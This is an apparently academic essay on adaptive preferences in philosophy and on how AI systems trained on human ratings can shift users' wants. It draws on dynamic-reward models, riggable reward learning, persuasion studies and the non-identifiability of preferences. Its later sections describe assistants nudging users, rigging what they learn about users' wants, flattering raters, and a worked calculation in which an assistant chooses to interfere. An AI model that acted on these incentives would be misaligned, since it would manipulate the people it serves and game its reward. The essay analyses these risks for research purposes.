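In Elster's example, people before industrialisation have what they most want. Afterwards they would hate to go back, but they long for a still richer society, and their satisfaction is 8, compared with their grandparents' 10. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must therefore prefer the pre-industrial society. Elster finds this unacceptable, because having wants that are not just adapted to what is available can be worth some frustration. A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot choose between the two, because people in each society prefer their own to the other. Elster admits a gap in his argument, which is that a utilitarian could discount the frustration if false hopes caused it. He sees no simple way to tell false hopes from higher aspirations.

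Adaptive preferences are, roughly, preferences that shift in favour of one's present situation. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) proved that, given some technical conditions, a person with such preferences never returns to her starting point through a series of changes that each look like an improvement at the time. An economist can therefore rank situations by which ones such a series can reach. The opposite tendency, craving whatever one has less of, can lead a person to trade her way down to less of everything. Elster describes an example that von Weizsäcker had given four decades earlier, in which a person starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half of another. She swaps this for (3/4, 1/2), then for (1/4, 3/4), then for (3/8, 1/4). Each trade gives her more of the good she was shortest of, but her total falls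 from 2 units to 0.625.

That result allows a form of welfare economics when preferences change, but it doesn't resolve Sen's concern. The ranking still depends on what people at each step regard as an improvement, and a woman who has stopped wanting freedom may never take the step towards it.

### What makes an adapted preference defective

Elster places the fault in how the preference came about. He says he can list many processes that make a want less than autonomous but cannot define autonomy. He does offer a sufficient condition for ruling out sour grapes. If someone wants to do x, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to, then necessity has not produced her want. The philosopher Ben Colburn tries to supply a definition of autonomy. He argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it is covert, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains her preference.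 If the woman realised that she thinks poorly of the clinic only because it closed, she could hardly keep trusting that opinion. By contrast, someone who plans her own character knows why her wants have changed.

Some troubling preferences do not form covertly. A woman may knowingly resign herself to a violent home because she has nowhere else to go, and over the years stop wanting to leave. She could explain her preference, so anyone who objects to it has to consider its content. Nussbaum does this by comparing the preference with a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including health, shelter and relationships. The philosopher Serene Khader also appeals to human flourishing, but she adds further criteria. In her account, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably change if the person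 examined it and lived in better conditions. Under these criteria, an outsider has to look at the person's circumstances and reason with her before concluding that her preference is defective.

If we judge a preference by its content, whether it is adaptive may seem irrelevant. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are problematic, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic. Everyday cases give his argument some support. A boy who wanted to be an astronaut may become a contented teacher after learning that he is too short-sighted to fly, and few people would call his contentment a defect. A wish to stay in a violent home would be just as worrying in someone who had always had somewhere else to go.

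Donald Bruckner also defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal, so the teacher's preference is sound if the teacher stands by it after thinking it over. But adaptation can also affect the appraisal, since someone who has learned to expect little may approve of doing so.

Harriet Baber objects to the examples themselves. She argues that the deprived people whom Nussbaum describes mostly do not prefer their conditions. They make the best of poor options and would choose better ones if they had them and knew about them. A theory that measures welfare by preferences can therefore explain why they are badly off. When people really have come to like bad conditions, Baber thinks that getting what they want still usually benefits them, and that their misfortune is that they lack something they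 would like more. Much of this can be tested. If the woman books an appointment on the day the clinic reopens, she never preferred to go without a doctor. Baber and Nussbaum will disagree about what is good for her if she declines a free appointment that she could easily get to.

Two replies try to keep some role for adaptation. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) answers Dorsey by arguing that adaptive preferences are faulty when they are irrational, which would make the fox's preference faulty but not the teacher's. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from that of another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. A researcher who asked her at only one of those times would learn only one of these standpoints.

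### Disabled people's reports of a good life

Disabled people's reports about their own lives are a hard case for all these accounts. Most report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). A review by Avram Hiller, which the encyclopedia discusses, finds that most studies show somewhat lower ratings among disabled people than among non-disabled people, and much lower ones for certain disabilities, though advocates sometimes claim that there is no difference. Hiller doesn't think that discrimination explains the whole difference, but he finds strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. Sceptics discount reports of a high quality of life because they think the speakers have adapted, like the fox.

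People adapt to disability in several ways, which affect well-being differently. They learn new skills, which can improve their lives on any theory of well-being. They get used to unpleasant sensations, which helps if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. They also change their goals and start comparing themselves with different people. Adopting goals that are easier to reach improves a life if well-being consists of fulfilled desires, but on an objective list theory it may add only a feeling of satisfaction.

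Elster's account would discount fewer of these reports than the sceptics do. A woman who loses the use of her legs, takes up wheelchair basketball and comes to love it has learned something, and if she chose her new goals deliberately, she has planned her character. His complaint applies only if a hidden drive has lowered her opinion of what she can no longer do. For most disabilities, nobody can test this by restoring the lost ability and seeing whether the person's preferences change back. His condition that a person be free to do otherwise doesn't help either, because nobody discounts a sighted person's love of painting on the grounds that she never had the option of living without sight. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that accounts based on autonomy and accounts based on well-being should both reject blanket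 claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's reports.

Content accounts have had difficulty with disability. Nussbaum's early lists of basic capabilities included the use of all five senses. Because she held that a flourishing life requires every basic capability, her lists implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has described the capability more generally, as being able to use the senses, imagine, think and reason. Jerome Segal objects that people who lack something on Nussbaum's list can still have very good lives, and according to the encyclopedia there is no clear basis for fixing a minimum set.

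Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", replies more generally to people who discount the reports. The question at issue is whether disability makes a life worse, and a critic who rejects a disabled person's testimony on the grounds that she has settled for a worse option has already assumed the answer. To discount the testimony fairly, the critic needs independent evidence that the option is worse.

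Barnes's argument doesn't show that every report is correct. "I value my life as it is" is easier to accept than "I would be no better off without my disability", because the second claim compares the speaker's life with one she may never have lived. Non-disabled people who claim that her life is worse usually haven't lived both lives either, and the research shows that they underestimate her satisfaction. People who became disabled as adults have lived both ways, though their memories of the earlier life may have changed.

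According to Dorsey, the fact that someone has adapted is not by itself a reason to doubt her preference. Baber's approach suggests asking what else she would choose. A man who is happy with his life in a wheelchair, for example, may still want lifts in the stations. Begon removes part of the dispute by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to what benefits a person from those that are a poor guide to what society owes her. Someone who has never had accessible transport may rationally not miss it and still be entitled to it. A government can therefore set her preference aside when it plans bus services without implying that she is confused about her own life.

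### Experiments on choosing and liking

Elster's mechanism requires that people lower their opinion of what they cannot have. The best-known experiments test a related idea, that people change their opinions to fit a choice they have made. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. They repeated Brehm's design, known as the free-choice paradigm, for half a century, and many took the spread as evidence that people reduce dissonance by changing what they like.

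Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, that the standard design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating measures liking imperfectly, and the choice gives further information about it. Take a woman who rates two posters 6 out of 10, although her real and unchanging liking is 7 for one and 5 for the other. She picks the one she likes more 80 percent of the time. If her second ratings are right on average, the expected ratings are

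chosen poster: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6

rejected poster: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4

A gap of 1.2 has appeared where the first ratings showed none, even though her liking did not change. The choice only helped reveal which poster she had liked more from the start.

Chen and Risen therefore compared the usual order with one in which people gave both sets of ratings before they chose. A choice cannot affect ratings already given, yet a spread appeared in this group too. In the example, both groups would show a gap of 1.2, and only a larger gap in the group that chose between the ratings would be evidence of real change. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a meta-analysis of experiments designed to avoid this problem, still found a moderate effect.

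Choosing between things does seem to change somewhat how much people like them, though the older studies could not establish this. The experiments give only limited support to Elster's story, because their participants freely gave up a poster or a toaster and rated it again soon afterwards. The fox had no choice, and adapting to poverty would take years and involve things that matter far more.

The statistical mistake can also affect research on raters. Suppose a developer finds that people who stopped going to the clinic while it was open now rate it lower than those who kept going, and concludes that their opinions adapted. Some of them may have stopped because they already disliked it, even if both groups gave it the same ratings earlier. A closure that affects everyone in a town avoids this problem, because people do not choose whether they lose the clinic.

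### What one would have to know about a rater

A developer cannot tell from a vote for answer A whether the voter has adapted, and the accounts differ in what else the developer would need to find out. For Elster and Colburn, it is the history of the preference, meaning which options the rater had when it formed and whether she is aware of why she holds it. A developer could ask raters where they live and whether they can see a doctor, but asking them why they prefer A is less useful, since people cannot report a process they are unaware of. Past choices are an imperfect substitute. Elster notes that someone prone to adaptation might show preferences that shift whenever her options do, but he adds that the tendency need not be a constant feature of her character and concludes that "ethics needs history".

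On Baber's view, we need to know how the rater responds to wider options. The best way to find out would be to provide them, for instance by giving some raters without a doctor a free appointment and comparing their later votes with those of similar raters who did not get one. If the first group shifts towards B, lack of access explains some of the earlier votes for A, although learning could also explain part of the change. Asking people to imagine an appointment is far cheaper but less reliable, because a person who has adapted may have trouble imagining that she would want one. Bruckner would also ask whether the rater stands by her preference, and Khader would ask whether she keeps it after discussion and under better conditions.

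A developer who follows Nussbaum needs less information about the rater but more agreement about what is good for people. Because health is on Nussbaum's list, an answer that leaves anaemia untreated is bad even if many raters have got used to being tired. The list can be wrong, as it was about blind and deaf people. Nussbaum changed it to recognise how well many disabled people live, and much of the evidence for that comes from the kind of testimony the sceptics wanted to discount.

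## When the AI system changes what people want

An AI system trained on people's ratings can change the preferences behind those ratings. It can therefore earn a higher score either by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide. Ordinary reward training doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A reward that depends on present wants

The standard model for training a system by reward is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

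- a set of states, s, describing the world,
- a set of preference parameters, θ, each standing for one way in which the person might evaluate things,
- a set of actions, a,
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a), for the probability of the next state and the next preferences,
- a reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), for the value of a move to a person whose preferences are θ.

The rule for θ′, the person's next preferences, includes the system's action, so what the system does now affects the preferences the person will later use to judge it.

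Suppose a woman values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of scrolling through videos at 4 (the numbers are invented). Left alone, she reads. If her assistant nudges her towards the videos once, she scrolls that evening, and by the end of it she values scrolling at 12 and reading at 2. The change lasts. The totals over ten evenings are as follows.

| | By her earlier wants | By her later wants | By her wants on each evening |
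|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge, she reads | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| One nudge, she scrolls | 40 | 120 | 112 |

The nudge was right by her later preferences and wrong by her earlier ones. Carroll and his co-authors call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Better data would not resolve the ambiguity, since both sets of preferences accurately reflect what she wants at the time.

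We might try to avoid the problem by treating her wants as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the most natural version of this amounts to using the last column, which favors the nudge. That column also adds points from two different sets of wants, which isn't valid for learned scores because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. If we subtract 8 from both of her later values, scrolling is worth 4 and reading −6, and she makes the same choices. But the nudge's total in the last column falls from 112 to 40, and reading now has the higher total.

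### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to the ten evenings, using the values first given.

| Notion | Which wants score an evening | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those she has that evening | nudges, 112 against 100 |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | nudges, 120 against 100 |
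| Myopic reward | those she has that evening, ignoring all later evenings | leaves her reading, 10 against 4 |
| Initial reward | those she began with | leaves her reading, 100 against 40 |
| Privileged reward | those the developer considers correct | depends on the developer |
| Natural shifts reward | those she would have had without the system | leaves her reading, 100 against 40 |
| Constrained real-time reward | those she has that evening, provided the system has not altered them | leaves her reading |
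| ParetoUD | all those she could come to have | leaves her reading |

Real-time, final and myopic reward are all based on wants that the person actually has at some point. Under real-time reward, the nudge lowers the total by 6 points on the first evening and raises it by 2 on each later one, so its net effect is positive from the fifth evening on. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward. Final reward favours the nudge even if there is only one evening, because by the end of it she values scrolling at 12. Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

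Myopic reward removes the incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but not the incentive to influence them for immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention today and reduces trust later, and a system that ignores the future has no reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. A myopic system is also worse at tasks that take time, such as teaching.

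Initial and privileged reward both use a fixed standard. If the woman already prefers scrolling when the developer learns her reward, a system that follows her initial wants will keep her scrolling, and will nudge her back if she starts to lose interest. Retraining the reward model every few months might not help, because she would keep saying she prefers the videos. Following someone's initial wants can even make them lose those wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. By his initial wants, the assistant should push him into poetry, and should keep pushing even after he becomes a poet and hates it. Choosing a privileged set of wants could avoid a bad starting point, but only if the developer already knows which wants are correct.

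Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the model, a system influences someone's preferences if they develop differently from this baseline. Natural shifts reward allows for people changing their minds on their own, but it gives the system no credit for helping their preferences develop better than they would have alone. A system maximizing it would also still push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids every departure from the baseline, which rules out much of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. Carroll and colleagues concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice.

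ParetoUD, their own proposal (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats under one set of wants without doing worse under another. The nudge fails because it scores 40 under her earlier wants, against 100 for doing nothing. But suppose the assistant could find her better books, which raise the value of each evening's reading by 1 under both sets of wants. Over ten evenings, the total rises from 100 to 110 under her earlier wants and from 20 to 30 under her later ones, so ParetoUD recommends the books. ParetoUD is too cautious when someone has to get past an initial reluctance, because it rejects any change that is worse than doing nothing under even one reachable set of wants.

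Two more of their examples show why a ninth formula would probably not do better. Bob does not want his assistant to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to believe them and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even on days when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same numbers, so someone who thinks an AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana cannot get both results from a rule that uses only those numbers. A richer description might distinguish the cases, for instance by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false, but somebody would have to decide that this matters. The examples are also tiny and assume that the developer knows every set of wants and how each one arises. Real developers face a harder problem because they know far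 less.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

A system can also increase its reward by influencing what it learns about people's wants, without changing the wants themselves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and uses the answer to decide which career counts as success. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1.

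They define two desirable properties. A learning process is unriggable if

sum over all possible histories h of P(h given the policy) × (average reward function learned from h)

is the same for every policy, a policy being the agent's way of choosing actions. Otherwise it is riggable. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable, because the child picks the career by picking the parent. The stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the reward depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can reveal these but not alter them. This holds if the parents agree with each other and the child doesn't yet know what they think.

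If asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both standards, since it loses a point whether success means banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, and that every riggable process would lead an agent to do so under some relabelling of the rewards.

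In a small simulation, an agent also learned to avoid asking. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, the agent's reward was an equal mix of the doctor's and banker's rewards. It therefore went directly to the banker's money and scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for a move. It scored −0.1 under the doctor's reward, which was the correct one.

Unriggable learning can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The agent is still equally likely to end up with a reward for a white win or a reward for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

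An assistant could rig what it learns by choosing when to ask for a rating. Suppose the tired woman wants comfort in the evening and a diagnosis in the morning. If comfort is easier to supply, an assistant that maximises whatever reward it learns will ask in the evening. The pipeline that OpenAI described in 2022 gives the assistant less opportunity to do this, because the raters had given their judgments before the final stage of training began. The opportunity returns when a developer trains repeatedly on ratings from people who have been using the system between rounds.

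Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by interfering. For the tired woman, the assistant would use the ratings she would have given had she never used it. That protects her from its nudges, but it also discards anything she learned from it, including that anaemia is treatable. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a developer who wants to rule out influence has to settle a great deal in advance.

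### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever developers do, so the task is to govern how. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Their model builds on the one by Carroll and colleagues but tracks beliefs separately from preferences, and the system's actions separately from the way it presents options. The system tries to raise a person's well-being over the whole course of the interaction, within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

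1. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers.
2. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much regret what happened.
3. Bounded influence limits how far preferences move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
4. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a preference do not grow, on average.
5. Empowerment tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

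The nudge from reading to scrolling could pass most of these tests. The woman may have all her facts right. She is pleased when she looks back, because reflective endorsement uses the preferences she ends up with. Her layers of preference may also agree, if she no longer thinks of herself as a reader. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to serve deeper commitments, but their coherence formula only adds up disagreement, so a system could lower the total by weakening the deeper commitment, leaving her with fewer conflicting wants, like Elster's fox.

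Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to stop the nudge. If we measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes in value, reading falls by 8 and scrolling rises by 8, so her preferences move 16 points from the baseline. A cap of 10 would block this, but it would also block the reverse change, in which an assistant helps a compulsive scroller enjoy books again. Kanwal and Tran describe one of their limits as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at every moment, so a slow change would eventually reach it too.

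Much therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a good human tutor in education, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The well-being that the system is meant to raise includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" and the satisfaction of preferences. Nobody can observe it directly, and the definition includes no rule for when the two parts conflict, as with the woman who understands the risk and declines the blood test. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are normative choices and that somebody must still decide which changes count as improvements. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Its most usable part is probably the constraint on factual beliefs, because evidence can often show that a belief is false.

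### Evidence that conversation changes beliefs

If the tired woman learns that anaemia is treatable and now wants a blood test, her belief has changed, but she still wants to feel well. If she comes to prefer the assistant's company to her sister's, her underlying wants may have changed. Carroll and colleagues use θ to represent both kinds of change because ratings mix them together, though they doubt that a change of belief should normally count as a change of reward.

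The largest recent experiments concern opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation (median 14 minutes). AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and champion debaters by about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, which changes opinions by changing beliefs.

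In an earlier set of experiments, also with adults in the UK, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after one month. This matters for reward learning because a developer who collects ratings at the end of a conversation measures people's opinions when the system's influence is near its peak.

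Changed opinions are also a poor guide to changed behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions that shifted attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and how much people said they had learned was correlated with attitude change but not with signing. Something other than information made people sign, but it need not have been a new want, since a person may sign to be agreeable. Similarly, in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity, but a single gift doesn't show that the donor has come to care more about the cause.

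Moral judgements are closer to what people want for its own sake. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and were still shifted two weeks later. The follow-up comparison included about 45 people after two outliers were removed, and its p-value of 0.043 is just below the usual threshold, so the title overstates the evidence.

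*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a larger study with 400 participants, found that reflective conversations led by an AI system raised intellectual humility (roughly, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong) by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was the same size after 14 days. Many people might welcome this change, and a person who is readier to admit mistakes is better placed to notice an unwelcome change in herself, but a strict cap on influence would still count it against the system.

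### Evidence that conversation changes wants

Some of what people want from AI systems changes with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to systems that sought a personal relationship or avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking systems more engaging by 11 percentage points, but this appeal faded. Developers usually train on ratings from first encounters, which in this study overestimated how much people would approve of such behaviour later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study with twelve sessions, reports that sycophantic AI also changed how people experienced interacting with others.

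The best evidence that an AI system can change what people want comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. The random assignment rules out the explanation that people who talk to AI systems already liked them more.

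A further study, run with OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences about whom to talk to on personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the dynamic-reward model, the system's actions moved θ towards a preference for more of the system. A developer who used these people's later choices as a reward would be rewarding the system for changing their preferences.

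It is less clear whether the shift is harmful. People went into the experiments expecting humans to give more emotional support than AI systems, and some may have found the AI better than they had feared. That would be learning, which Elster welcomes, and Shi and colleagues suggest that exposure may update people's beliefs about what AI can offer. Others may have got used to a listener who is always available and never needs support in return, and become less interested in talking to friends. Either change would lead someone to open the app again, so their continued use doesn't show which one occurred.

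## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Continued use of an AI system is one of many behaviours that have several possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants if the observer is free to decide what counts as a mistake.

### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

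Their model splits a person into two parts. The reward, R, states how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. Her policy, π, is what she does in every possible situation. The three are related by

π = p(R)

An observer wants to infer R from π. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so collecting more data cannot help.

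Take any reward at all, such as a wish to stay ill. Now define a planner that produces the woman's actual behaviour whatever reward it receives. Applied to the wish to stay ill, this planner gives exactly π, so the pair fits everything she does. The same construction works for every other reward, which means that her behaviour rules none of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They also give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

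- She values nothing, and her planner ignores rewards and simply produces π.
- She values whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0, and her planner always picks the action with the highest reward. She never makes a mistake.
- She values whatever she does at −1 and everything else at 0, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. She never does anything right.

The opposite of the true explanation fits a person's behaviour equally well. Suppose p is the person's real planner and R is their real reward, and define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. For example, a woman who competently seeks health acts exactly like one who wants to be ill and is systematically bad at it.

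Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even a perfectly rational person's actions usually fit several rewards, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. They cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that observations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity when the observer knows how the person plans. When the observer doesn't know this, more environments need not help, since the person's policy π already specifies what they do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

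### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that this would eliminate the woman who is expertly bad at being ill. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is called Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

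1. Every pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour also generates it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short instruction turns π into each of the three absurd pairs. One such instruction is "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else".
3. Each absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

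Turning the true pair of reward function and decision procedure into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the reverse. Observing more of the person's behaviour doesn't help either, because both explanations predict it perfectly.

What counts as "almost" depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true pair could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for it, which would make it the simplest pair. The proof excludes such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, have short programs.

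Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible explanation has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what these people really wanted would have to state the strength of the bias for each product, and perhaps for each person. This part of the argument is informal, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, since simplicity can't identify the true pair even if the explanations are only equally simple.

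Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't rule out absurd explanations either, because an observer can meet the requirement by using one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

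### The same problem in ratings

Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a plain one, and 70 percent choose the flattering one. In reward learning, the rule that turns values into votes is called the planner, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry formula with β at 1 and no bias. Under these assumptions, the flattering answer's value exceeds the plain one's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The table shows other assumptions that fit the votes equally well.

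| What the developer assumes | Value of the flattery | Bias towards it | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like flattery and make only random errors | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Flattery is worthless but sways them | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| They like it a little and it also sways them | 0.40 | 0.45 | 70% |
| It is bad for them but sways them strongly | −1.00 | 1.85 | 70% |
| They tend to pick what they value less (β = −1) | −0.85 | 0 | 70% |

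With β at 1, any combination of value and bias that adds up to 0.85 fits the votes equally well. Ten thousand more votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help determine how much of it is value and how much is bias.

The division greatly affects the trained model. With λ at 0.1, a developer who attributes the whole gap to value gets a model that favours the flattering answer by about 5,000 to 1. A developer who instead sets the value at −1 gets a model that favours the plain answer by about 22,000 to 1.

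Caution can at most halve the worst possible loss. Suppose the developer thinks the flattery is worth either 0.85 or −0.85. A model that always flatters loses 0.85 per answer if the value is negative, and a model that never flatters loses 0.85 if it is positive. Flattering half the time loses 0.425 on average in both cases, and no other mixture guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this limit holds generally, because a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever a system does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

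Asking raters whether the flattery swayed them does not solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. A rater who says "no" may value flattery or may not have noticed its effect. A developer who believes the answers is assuming that people report their own biases correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

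### Comparing conditions

A developer can make progress by changing one thing at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 77 percent of raters choose the flattering answer when it appears first and 62 percent when it appears second. The gaps are 1.21 and 0.49. If appearing first adds s to an answer, and g is the gap without any effect of order, then

g + s = 1.21 and g − s = 0.49

so s is 0.36 and g is 0.85. The developer can now remove the effect of order from every comparison, even one that raters saw in only one order, if the effect is the same for all pairs.

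The votes show that order affects people's choices, but not that this effect is an error. To call it an error, the developer has to assume that an answer is worth the same wherever it appears on the screen, which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply it.

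The remaining 0.85 still mixes a taste for flattery with a bias towards it. To separate them, the developer needs a condition that removes the bias and leaves the value unchanged. The developer could try having other people judge the same answers, since the flattery isn't aimed at them. Suppose 70 percent of those who asked the question choose the flattering answer, but only 55 percent of outsiders do. The gaps are 0.85 for the askers and 0.20 for the outsiders, a difference of 0.65.

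If being flattered distorts judgement, the 0.65 is bias. But praise may be a real pleasure that only the person praised can enjoy, in which case the 0.65 is value that the outsiders have missed. The other 0.20 could be a bias that both groups share. The experiment is still useful because it narrows a vague dispute about flattery to whether 0.65 of the gap is bias or value, though this cannot be determined from the votes.

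Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same difficulty affects manipulation. They imagine a person who behaves differently after a system has interfered with her, like the woman whose assistant nudged her from reading to scrolling. She may be rational throughout and want different things before and after the nudge. She may still want to read, and the nudge has overridden her judgement. Or the nudge may have overridden her judgement and, by coincidence, made her do what she now wants. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so anyone who says the nudge distorted her choices is assuming that her real wants stayed the same.

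Even slight doubt about which of a person's wants count can give an assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, and the assistant is 99 percent sure that her original wants are the ones that count. Interfering would be worth 9.95 by her original wants and 100 by the wants it would create. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.85, which is more than 10, so the assistant interferes.

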